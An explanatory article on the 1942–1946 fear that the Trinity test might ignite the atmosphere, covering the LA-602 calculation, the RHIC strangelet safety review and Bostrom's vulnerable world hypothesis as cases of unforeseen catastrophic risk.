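# The Atmospheric Ignition Calculation and the Trinity Test as a Case of Unforeseen Catastrophic Risk

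## What was the fear, and what is a "surprising strangelet"?

Atmospheric ignition is a hypothetical catastrophe in which the heat of a nuclear explosion starts a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air, and the reaction spreads through the whole atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, while he and his colleagues were planning the first atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime weapons programme. Calculations indicated that any such reaction would die out, and on 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, without igniting the air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946.

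The episode later became an example in the study of catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to introduce his account of technologies that could devastate civilization even though nobody wants them to. He calls such a danger a Type-0 vulnerability, or "surprising strangelets", after an imagined accident in a particle accelerator. Bostrom treats the strangelet as the clearer example, because the wartime race with Germany complicates the bomb's case.

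### Why heat might have set off the air

Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains that the feared "ignition" was a nuclear chain reaction, which changes the nuclei at the centres of atoms and releases far more energy than a chemical reaction such as fire. Nobody feared ordinary burning, because people would already have known if the gases of the air burned readily in oxygen.

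Nuclei can release energy in two ways. In fission, a heavy nucleus such as uranium or plutonium splits into lighter ones and releases neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and the chain reaction can start in cold metal. In fusion, two light nuclei join into a heavier one. Both are positively charged and repel each other, and the nuclear force that would bind them acts only when they almost touch. The Coulomb barrier is the energy needed to overcome this repulsion, and it grows with the product of the two charges. A hydrogen nucleus has one unit of charge and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance.

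Heat helps because nuclei in a hotter gas move faster, so they collide harder and get closer together before their repulsion turns them back. Some nuclei always move much faster than average, and quantum mechanics occasionally lets a nucleus pass through the repulsive barrier without enough energy to go over it. The fusion rate therefore climbs steeply with temperature, without a sharp threshold.

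Physicists express temperatures this high in a unit of energy, the MeV (million electronvolts), with one MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion kelvin. The centre of the Sun, at roughly 15 million kelvin, is little more than a thousandth of an MeV, whereas the barrier between two nitrogen nuclei is between 8 and 9 MeV. Density also matters, because crowded nuclei meet more often. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, the nuclear physicist Michael Wiescher says that fusion in stars occurs at hundreds of millions of degrees and at 10,000 to 100,000 times the density of air.

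Teller worried because a fission bomb would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth, comparable with those inside the Sun. If some nuclei in the heated air fused, the energy they released would heat the air next to them, more nuclei would fuse there, and so on outward. The physicists chiefly examined fusion between nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the atmosphere. Popular accounts, including Hackaday's, describe hydrogen fusing into helium, but hydrogen is scarce in air. It is plentiful in water, which is why a second worry concerned the oceans.

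A few fusion reactions would not be enough to ignite the atmosphere. Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to its surroundings, chiefly as radiation. Otherwise, the air cools, the fusion rate falls and the reaction stops. A match can char a wet log without setting it alight for a similar reason: the damp wood loses heat faster than the charring supplies it. The calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature considered.

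Teller took the problem to colleagues who could check it, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion and the head of the project's theoretical division. Bethe's recollections appear in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Just before Trinity, Enrico Fermi is supposed to have taken bets, as a joke, on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew by then that the atmosphere would not ignite.

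### The urn of inventions

Bostrom is interested mainly in what would have happened if the answer had been yes. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

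The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present situation, in which states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible and no authority can reliably settle global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

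The threshold for "devastation" is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza as a share of population, and that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. The threshold is well below extinction, and an ignited atmosphere would have far exceeded it.

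Bostrom thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under present institutions. He says that he implicitly believed this for most of his life, but that Bostrom's hypothesis has led him to doubt whether open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

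### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the damage comes about.

A Type-1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it. Bostrom's example is a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

In Type-2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors can cause civilization-devastating harm and have incentives to do so. Two nuclear powers might be in this position if whichever side struck first could destroy the other's weapons and survive.

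In Type-2b, "worse global warming", no single actor can do much harm, but many have reason to do a little, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that ordinary emissions would cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the roughly 3 degrees actually forecast.

The remaining type, Type-0, requires neither malice nor a destructive incentive. Bostrom defines it as a technology having a hidden risk such that "the default outcome when it is discovered is inadvertent civilizational ...". People who apply ordinary scrutiny will miss the risk, and normal use of the technology is enough to cause the devastation. Bostrom uses "inadvertent" in a narrower sense than "unintended". The people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated with everyone else, because they mistakenly believed that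 the benefits outweighed the harms. He also describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people required has shrunk to zero.

Most inventions carry a negligible risk of this kind. Bostrom expects the risk to become significant mainly when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions. The heat of the first atomic bomb was such a condition.

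Nielsen shows how a danger on this scale could stay hidden from competent people, using an example that breaks no law of physics. An imaginary planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface strewn with grains of magnesium, each under a thin coat of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Yet with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could light the magnesium, which burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and take the oxygen from it. The fire would then feed on the gas that had seemed to prevent it, and could cross the planet. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then the fire would be trivial to start. Nielsen is concerned with recipes that somebody might use deliberately, but a chemist on that planet could just as easily start the fire by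 accident during an experiment.

### The strangelet

The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of smaller particles, called "up" and "down" quarks. A third kind, the "strange" quark, is heavier, and the known particles that contain it decay quickly. But theorists have speculated that matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. This hypothetical substance is called strange matter, and a strangelet is a small lump of it, with a mass comparable to that of a nucleus.

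Strangelets reached the newspapers in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Members of the public had asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in a published reply, then added, apparently as an afterthought, that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Wilczek meant to reassure people and thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the remark set off a scare. Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger.

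*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, describes how the catastrophe would have to happen. A collision produces a strangelet with negative electric charge, which comes to rest in the surrounding material. It attracts an ordinary nucleus, which is positive, absorbs several of its protons and neutrons, releases energy and grows. The strangelet now has a positive charge, but if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, it captures electrons until it is negative again, and then absorbs the next nucleus. Strangelets have no maximum size, so the process could continue as long as there was matter to absorb. A positive strangelet would do no harm, because it would meet the same Coulomb barrier that keeps nitrogen nuclei apart.

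This process differs from fusion in the air, but the two share a structure. *Don't Fear the Strangelet*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes every runaway reaction in terms of a carrier that converts fuel. The reaction must release energy and produce more of the carrier than it uses up. The carrier is the neutron in a fission bomb, heat in Teller's scenario, and the strangelet in the accelerator scenario.

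For RHIC to be dangerous, four things would have to be true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to survive long enough to do harm, its most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make it. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold, dense objects, while the collisions reach temperatures of 100 MeV or more, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

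They also estimated the probability. Collision data suggested that each proton or neutron added to a clump multiplies the chance of its forming by about 0.02, and an earlier estimate was that each strange quark multiplies it by a further 0.2. A deuteron, a clump of two, forms in nearly every collision. Building up from there to a strangelet of mass 20 and charge −1 takes 18 additions and 22 strange quarks, so the chance per collision is about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or one in 10⁴⁶. RHIC was to produce some 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in its lifetime, for a total chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, even on the generous assumptions that such a strangelet could exist and that every suitable clump would turn into one.

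The Moon's survival is separate evidence against the danger. Cosmic rays, fast nuclei from space, have struck it for billions of years and have caused about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei on its surface without destroying it. This argument fails under sufficiently contrived assumptions, for instance that only gold nuclei produce strangelets, and the Brookhaven physicists did not base their case on it. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which assessed the larger collider at CERN near Geneva, later found that RHIC's own data strengthened the case against strangelet production, and Physics Today's *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (2009) reported that a search of lunar soil had found none.

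Bostrom accepts that, according to the analysis, a strangelet disaster has a "completely negligible" chance of occurring. The strangelet is called "surprising" because physicists would be very surprised if an experiment did convert the planet into strange matter. If that happened, either the analysis was right and the world was extraordinarily unlucky, or the analysis contained a flaw that nobody had noticed. Bostrom considers the second explanation far more likely.

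### The questions that remain

The Trinity calculation could have had a hidden flaw, just as the RHIC safety argument could. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, judged the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt" while granting that somebody can always invent a hypothesis that the argument does not cover. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions on which Wilczek had ruled out black holes at accelerators. And in 1954 American weapons scientists badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo. How did the Manhattan Project physicists reach their answer about atmospheric ignition, and how much did they know, rather than assume, on the morning of the test?

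Other questions concern the decision more than the physics. If a careful calculation had left a small chance of ignition, it is unclear whether going ahead would have been reckless or a gamble that the war had forced on the people in charge. It is also unclear who had the right to take that risk on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom sees a possible present-day counterpart in the race to build machine superintelligence, where a developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a less cautious rival. Teller's colleagues could at least compare the energy that hot air gains with the energy it loses, but it is unclear what a developer of such a system would compare.

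## What happened between 1942 and 1946?

The Manhattan Project physicists first discussed atmospheric ignition in the summer of 1942, and well before July 1945 those who did the calculations were satisfied that it would not happen. But LA-602, the full calculation that historians can read today, dates from thirteen months after the Trinity test. Participants told much of the earlier story decades later, often to journalists, and they disagree about the physics and about how worried anyone was. The table shows which events are known from documents of the time and which from later recollections.

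| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 1942 | At Berkeley, Teller asks whether a fission bomb could ignite the air, and Bethe calculates that this is extremely unlikely | Later recollections; an official history from 1946 confirms the meeting but does not mention the question there |
| Summer 1942 | Oppenheimer takes the question to Arthur Compton | Later recollections |
| 1943 | Konopinski and Teller write a report, LA-001 | References to the report, but no known copy |
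| 1943–1945 | Konopinski works on the problem at Los Alamos | Later recollections; the official history summarises an early calculation without naming him |
| July 1945 | Fermi jokingly takes bets on ignition | Later recollections |
| 16 July 1945 | James Conant sees the flash and thinks for a moment that the air has ignited | Notes he wrote the next day |
| 31 October 1945 | Teller writes to Fermi about the risk | Document of the time |
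| 15 March 1946 | Bethe publishes "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" | Document of the time |
| 14 August 1946 | Konopinski, Marvin and Teller issue LA-602 | Document of the time |

### Teller's question

The worry arose from plans for a second, larger weapon. Physics Today's *Hans in war and peace* recounts that in 1941 Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists came to call this fusion weapon the "Super". In June 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer became director of the bomb's design work, and late that month a small group of theorists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to plan it.

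*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) is the closest thing to a contemporary record of the meeting. Its two volumes on Los Alamos belong to Book 8 of the project's official history. David Hawkins, a philosopher who served as the project's historian, wrote the volume on the war years and signed its preface on 6 August 1946, but the laboratory did not distribute it until 1961. He names nine participants, including Oppenheimer, Bethe, Teller, Konopinski and Robert Serber. They spent much of the meeting on Teller's proposed fusion reaction in deuterium. They also roughly estimated the damage a bomb would do, partly by comparing it with disasters such as the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax.

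Hawkins does not mention atmospheric ignition in his account of the meeting. He discusses it some pages later as something that physicists examined in "the early period of the project". The link with Berkeley therefore depends on participants' later accounts.

*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints Horgan's 1991 interview with Bethe for Scientific American. Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. The plan for the Super assumed that the bomb's heat could make a large vessel of deuterium react. Teller suggested that the same heat might make two nitrogen nuclei collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a great deal of energy. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He remembered that Teller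 accepted this very quickly.

The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* dates Bethe's calculation to July 1942, which fits a conference that began at the end of June. Teller seems to have done some calculations before Bethe did, and not only raised the question, since the science writer Philip Ball reports in the magazine Nautilus that Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

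In a comment that Horgan prints below the interview, the historian Alex Wellerstein adds that the question came up after Teller had presented his ideas about the Super. Teller was trying to start a fusion reaction on purpose, so it was natural to ask whether the same method could start another one by accident.

### Oppenheimer's visit to Compton

Oppenheimer took the idea more seriously than Bethe did. According to Bethe, Oppenheimer "got quite excited", called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which then had overall responsibility for the physics of the bomb.

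Compton gave his own version in a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in 1959. As Nautilus retells it, Compton was on holiday at a lakeside house in Michigan when Oppenheimer telephoned to say he had to see him. Oppenheimer came by train, and Compton drove him to the lake, where they could talk in secret. They decided that the threat of a German bomb meant they had to continue, while the physicists tried to work out the size of the risk.

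Nautilus places this visit in July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos, which is almost certainly a year too late. In the version of his interview that Scientific American published, Bethe confirmed to his interviewer that the year was 1942. Teller's account also supports 1942. He said in an interview on the website Web of Stories that Compton considered the danger "one of the main arguments for us to have a separate place", meaning a new laboratory for the bomb. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the project's leaders had decided to form that laboratory by October 1942 and chose the Los Alamos site in November, so a conversation the following summer would have been too late to influence the decision.

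It is unclear whether the fear of ignition influenced the decision to create the new laboratory. Hawkins cites the difficulty of the work, the lack of an organization in one place, and secrecy, but doesn't mention ignition. However, he warns in his preface that an official record has to omit many "subjective factors", and a private fear of Compton's could easily be one of them.

Buck's interview with Compton calls for some caution. Inside Science quotes Compton telling her that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball doubts how much of the interview really took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. That overlap is a reason to distrust Buck's reporting, but it also means Compton had already published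 many of the words himself. The often-repeated figure of three chances in a million also comes from the interview, and Buck is a much less reliable source for it than for the quotations.

German leaders discussed a related fear in the same year. After the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues told the German High Command that a uranium bomb might be possible, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg whether the chain reaction might continue indefinitely. Speer wrote in his 1970 memoir that he got no definite answer and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star. Speer was asking about runaway fission, not fusion in the air, and his recollection is the only evidence offered for the exchange. Ball does not think this fear explains why Germany built no bomb. The German physicists doubted they could finish one in time to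 affect the war.

### Konopinski's work at Los Alamos

Scientists began arriving at Los Alamos in March 1943. In a longer extract from the 1991 interview, posted by a Physics Forums user called undefined314, Bethe says that Teller then "put a very good calculator on this problem", meaning Konopinski. According to Bethe, Konopinski and a colleague whose name the transcriber could not make out showed that ignition was "incredibly impossible" and wrote "one or two very good papers" that settled the question.

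Bethe's phrase does not establish when the papers were written. If the inaudible name was Cloyd Marvin's, at least one of them was probably LA-602, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote after the war. The other may have been a wartime report. Wellerstein says on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he has found references to an unpublished 1943 report on ignition by Konopinski and Teller, numbered LA-001, but has never seen it.

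He also finds the number LA-001 suspicious because it is so close to LA-1, the number of the *Los Alamos Primer*, which contains the notes of five lectures that Serber gave to new arrivals in April 1943. Somebody may have confused the two numbers, but is less likely to have confused the two texts. The table of contents in *The Los Alamos Primer* (Serber, 1992) lists 22 sections, on matters such as critical mass, damage and detonation, and none of the headings refers to fusion or the atmosphere. A separate 1943 paper on ignition could therefore have existed even if LA-001 was not its number.

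Teller remembered the work as a side task for his group of about half a dozen people. On Web of Stories he says that the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who came with the British mission, took over an important bomb calculation, while Teller turned to problems he thought suited him better. With Konopinski and a few others, he made "very thorough estimates" of whether the air could ignite. The British mission arrived some time after the laboratory opened, so Teller's account suggests that at least part of this work was done after the spring of 1943.

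Bethe's 1942 calculation may not have settled the matter for everyone. Hamming (1998), who worked as a mathematician at Los Alamos, recalls that a man asked him to check some arithmetic shortly before the first test in 1945. Hamming agreed, intending to give the job to a subordinate, and then asked what it was. The man said it was "the probability that the test bomb will ignite the whole atmosphere", and Hamming decided to check it himself. He told this story more than fifty years later and may have embellished it.

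### The morning of the test

On the eve of the test, the physicists were more openly concerned that the bomb would fail. Bethe told Horgan that he was worried about the initiator, the part that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction, because he had helped design it. Some of the scientists also ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Science Musings' *What didn't happen* gives Oppenheimer's guess as 300 tons of TNT and Bethe's as 8,000 tons. The actual explosion was equivalent to 18,600 tons.

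Bethe said that Fermi proposed bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension before the Trinity test, and that a few people may have accepted. In a more elaborate version in Science Musings, Fermi offered odds on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, and his colleagues did not appreciate the joke. Both accounts are later, but one document from the time confirms that people were joking about ignition on the morning of the test.

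*Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* (Conant, 1945) is an eyewitness account that James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific administrators, wrote on the afternoon after the test. He had been lying on his stomach at the base camp, ten miles from the bomb, facing away from it with his eyes open. He expected a quick, bright flash, but white light seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds. His "instantaneous reaction" was that something had gone wrong and that the atmosphere really had ignited, a danger "once discussed as a possibility and jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". He then rolled over and saw through his dark glass what looked like an enormous firework display of boiling, luminous vapours, which very soon began to fade.

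Conant's notes are the best evidence of the mood at the test, because he wrote them within two days, before there was any controversy to answer. His wording suggests that he thought of ignition as an old question that people now joked about. Yet it was the first explanation that came to him when the light lasted too long. Conant was a chemist and had not worked on the calculation, but Science Musings reports that the flash also briefly shook the confidence of Emilio Segrè, a nuclear physicist who had measured the properties of plutonium for the project.

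### From Teller's letter to LA-602

Teller returned to the subject on 31 October 1945, in a letter to Fermi that answered likely questions about the Super. In a passage reprinted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he wrote that careful calculations had shown "not the remotest possibility" that the Super would ignite the atmosphere, since its energy would be no more concentrated than an atomic bomb's. He thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions then had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

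It is striking that Teller wrote this three months after Trinity. Wellerstein suspects that he exaggerated the earlier uncertainty to make the Super, which he wanted to build, seem safer. That is plausible, because Teller writes in the next sentence of the letter that the danger of the Super lies in human behaviour and not in physics. But even if he did exaggerate, the letter shows that the physicists had reached conclusions about ignition before the test, and that Teller considered those conclusions less well supported than the ones he could offer in October.

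Bethe reassured the public during the same period. He told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, according to *Time*, that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. On 15 March 1946 he published "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The question was topical again because the United States was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of Pacific tests that was to include an underwater explosion. The physicist Percy Bridgman had written to Bethe to object to the risk, and an official at Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, on 13 March.

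LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946. Nobody has established why Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote it then. Wellerstein wonders whether Bridgman's objection prompted them; he says the timing roughly fits, but he does not know. A seminar notice from the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, gives the date as April 1946, which would place the report within weeks of Bridgman's letter. But the notice is weak evidence, and Wellerstein's full citation gives the August date. The government kept the report classified until 1973, so until then outsiders had to rely on articles such as Bethe's and Buck's to learn about the danger.

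The report was more cautious than Teller's letter. In October 1945 Teller had ruled out even a remote possibility of atmospheric ignition. Ten months later he and his co-authors concluded only that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, and they called further work on the subject highly desirable. The difference may be because the letter was meant to persuade, while the report was a technical paper for colleagues.

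### Two mistakes about the dates

Some popular accounts place the written calculation too early. Hackaday says Teller and Konopinski published their findings about six months before the Trinity test. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) makes the same claim and identifies the report by LA-602's title. That would be January 1945, which fits neither of the reports that historians cite. LA-602 came more than a year after the test, and the missing LA-001, if it existed, came at least eighteen months before the test.

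The opposite mistake is to think that nobody did the calculation until after the test. Jason Matheny made this claim as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a statement on the center's website. He wrote that "it was only after the Trinity Test that calculations were performed" to show why ignition would be impossible, and he urged governments to assess the risks of new technologies beforehand.

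Physicists appear to have worked on the ignition problem before the Trinity test, though someone who knew only the date on LA-602 could reasonably think otherwise. Teller's letter, written well before LA-602, refers to conclusions that the physicists had drawn by the time of the test. Hawkins, writing in 1946, places a calculation in the project's early period. Bethe, Teller and Hamming all later remembered work on the problem before July 1945, and they had no obvious reason to invent it. Matheny would have been right to say that no detailed calculation from before the test has come to light.

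### How worried were they?

Bethe was the most dismissive of the witnesses. In 1982, according to Nautilus, he said of Teller's idea, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." He added that he would not have bothered to go to Michigan in Oppenheimer's place. In 1991 he laughed about the idea, called it "absolute nonsense", and told Horgan that the thought never occurred to him at Trinity.

Compton remembered a grave conversation about whether the project should go on. Teller's account was somewhere between the two. He agreed that the estimates had proved "sufficiently" that the air could not ignite, but he described the confidence they gave as "one in a million" and said that postwar measurements and calculations had reduced the chance to practically nothing. *The Berkeley summer study*, an article for a Los Alamos anniversary, combines the different views, stating that Bethe had shown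 theoretically that ignition couldn't happen but that the worry was "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test".

Some of this disagreement reflects what each man had seen. Bethe pointed out that Compton never saw his calculation, or what he called "Konopinski's much better calculations", and so never settled the question in his own mind. Conant, too, was an administrator who had heard of the danger without working through the argument against it. Understandably, both men stayed uneasy for longer than Bethe, who had done the calculation himself.

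This does not explain Teller, who knew the calculations as well as anybody. If Bethe convinced him within days in 1942, it is odd that he had Konopinski work on the problem at Los Alamos, and odder that he told Fermi in 1945 that the test had carried more risk than the Super would. Teller may have wanted a more rigorous proof of something he already believed, or Bethe may have remembered the matter as more settled than it was. Wellerstein, in his comment for Horgan, thinks Bethe was probably playing down both the effort and the "lingering concerns" of 1945. Bethe had replied in print to an alarmist 1975 article by the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley, and Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991. Bethe's early testimony gives some support to the view that he was playing the matter down, because "extremely unlikely" is a weaker claim than "nonsense". Still, no account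 suggests that any physicist who had studied the problem closely expected the atmosphere to ignite.

### The missing calculation

The biggest gap in the record is the content of the calculation the physicists relied on at Trinity. Hawkins and colleagues come closest to describing it. In a survey of what the project knew when Los Alamos opened, Hawkins writes that physicists had given "the most careful attention" to the possibility of a fusion reaction in the light elements of the atmosphere or the Earth's crust. The physicists found that the easiest reaction to start, if any, would be between two nitrogen nuclei. They then made the pessimistic assumptions that only the most energetic of the possible reactions would occur and that the nuclei would react as readily as theory allowed.

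Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That was 100 times the temperature at which deuterium was expected to ignite, and an even larger multiple of a fission bomb's temperature. Hawkins concludes that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition.

If these figures date from 1943, the main argument of LA-602 was in place two years before the test. But Hawkins was writing in 1946, and he signed his preface eight days before the date on LA-602. He could have taken the figures from a draft of LA-602 and assigned them to the earlier period. Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, reads the passage as essentially a repetition of LA-602's results. He thinks the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar, but is unsure whether it was the same.

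The participants' memories do not settle the question, because they describe different physics. Bethe spoke of two nitrogen nuclei turning into oxygen and carbon. Teller said the collisions could produce neutrons, which would carry the reaction through the nitrogen. Compton's version begins with the hydrogen in sea water. Hamming remembered a probability, whereas Hawkins describes a comparison between energy gained and energy lost, which gives a margin instead. These accounts could describe parts of one investigation, or the physicists could have tried several approaches over three years.

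Teller's remark about "longer extrapolations" suggests that before the test the physicists had to extrapolate further beyond existing measurements, but in the passage that Wellerstein quotes, Teller does not say which quantities he meant. Unless a wartime paper turns up, anyone who wants to examine the argument in detail has to start with LA-602.

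## How did the calculation rule out a burning atmosphere?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found in LA-602 that, at any temperature, heated air would radiate energy faster than fusion could replace it. The margin was very large at the temperatures a real bomb produces, but it fell to a factor of about 1.6 at a temperature more than a thousand times higher. They therefore estimated how large a bomb it would take to reach that temperature, and found that a fireball of the necessary size would also lose energy in a second way.

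### What a spreading reaction requires

Fusion in air would produce fast-moving fragments of nuclei, which would heat the air by colliding with the nuclei and electrons around them. The energy passed to nuclei would make further fusion more likely, because faster nuclei fuse more often. But most of the energy passed to electrons would be lost, because hot electrons give off radiation that escapes through the air.

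For the reaction to spread, fusion must release energy faster than these losses remove it in each new region. LA-602 defines the ignition temperature as the one at which the two rates are equal, and examines whether air has such a temperature.

Bethe stated the same condition for the public in his March 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He compared an underwater explosion with the Sun, where fusion has continued for billions of years. The Sun's temperature falls so gradually from centre to surface that radiation carries heat outward very slowly. A bomb might heat a little water to the same temperature, but the surrounding water would be cold, and radiation would cool the hot spot almost at once. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, estimate that energy takes millions of years to travel out through the Sun. A star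 can therefore keep fusing at a rate far too low to sustain a reaction in the open air.

This comparison raises the objection that a large enough fireball might trap its own radiation, as a star does. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in. LA-602 answers in its introduction that trapped radiation has to be heated along with the air. The energy this takes rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so fusion would fall short of supplying it by many orders of magnitude.

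If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic metre of air fused, the reactions would release about 5.7 × 10¹³ joules. If the radiation trapped in that cubic metre absorbed this energy, it would reach about 17 million kelvin, slightly hotter than the centre of the Sun. Nitrogen hardly fuses at that temperature. Ignition therefore remained a concern only if the radiation escaped and the nuclei became far hotter than trapped radiation would allow.

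### A calculation that errs on purpose

The authors could not calculate the true rate of fusion in hot air, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. They adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". Wherever they were unsure of a number, they used a value that made ignition look easier than it probably was.

The result is a conservative bound. If hot air loses energy faster than it gains it even when the calculation assumes too much fusion, then real air, with less fusion, must lose energy by an even wider margin. This conclusion doesn't require knowing how far the assumed fusion rate exceeded the real one, provided that it did exceed it.

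The method can rule out ignition but cannot confirm it. If the exaggerated gain had exceeded the loss, the authors would have needed better measurements to tell whether the air was dangerous or they had merely exaggerated too much.

### How much energy could nitrogen supply?

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats nitrogen as the main danger because its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, carbon and argon, so rearranging them can release more energy.

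Two nitrogen nuclei together contain 14 protons and 14 neutrons, which can regroup in several ways. They can merge into a silicon nucleus and give off a gamma ray. They can also form aluminium and a proton, carbon and oxygen, or magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

LA-602 assumes that every reaction produces magnesium and an alpha particle and releases 17.7 MeV. Real collisions would have a mixture of outcomes, and forming carbon and oxygen, for example, releases only about 10 MeV. Merging into silicon releases more, about 27 MeV, but LA-602 excludes it for two reasons. Nuclei that collide this violently nearly always eject a particle instead of merging completely, and the gamma ray from a complete merger would carry its energy out of the heated air. LA-602 therefore treats 17.7 MeV as the highest release that could help sustain a chain reaction.

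They also needed to know how often the nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. It is measured in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. A cross section can be much smaller than the nucleus itself, because two nuclei may touch and separate without reacting.

As Wiescher and Langanke point out, no experimental data existed for these reactions. The authors estimated the target area from the size of the nuclei, which gave about 2 barns, and counted every contact as a reaction. The energy that fusion supplies, per nitrogen nucleus, is then:

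**gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q**

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and Q is the energy released by each reaction, 17.7 MeV. The cross section is σ, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The brackets mean an average over the speeds in a gas at a given temperature. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

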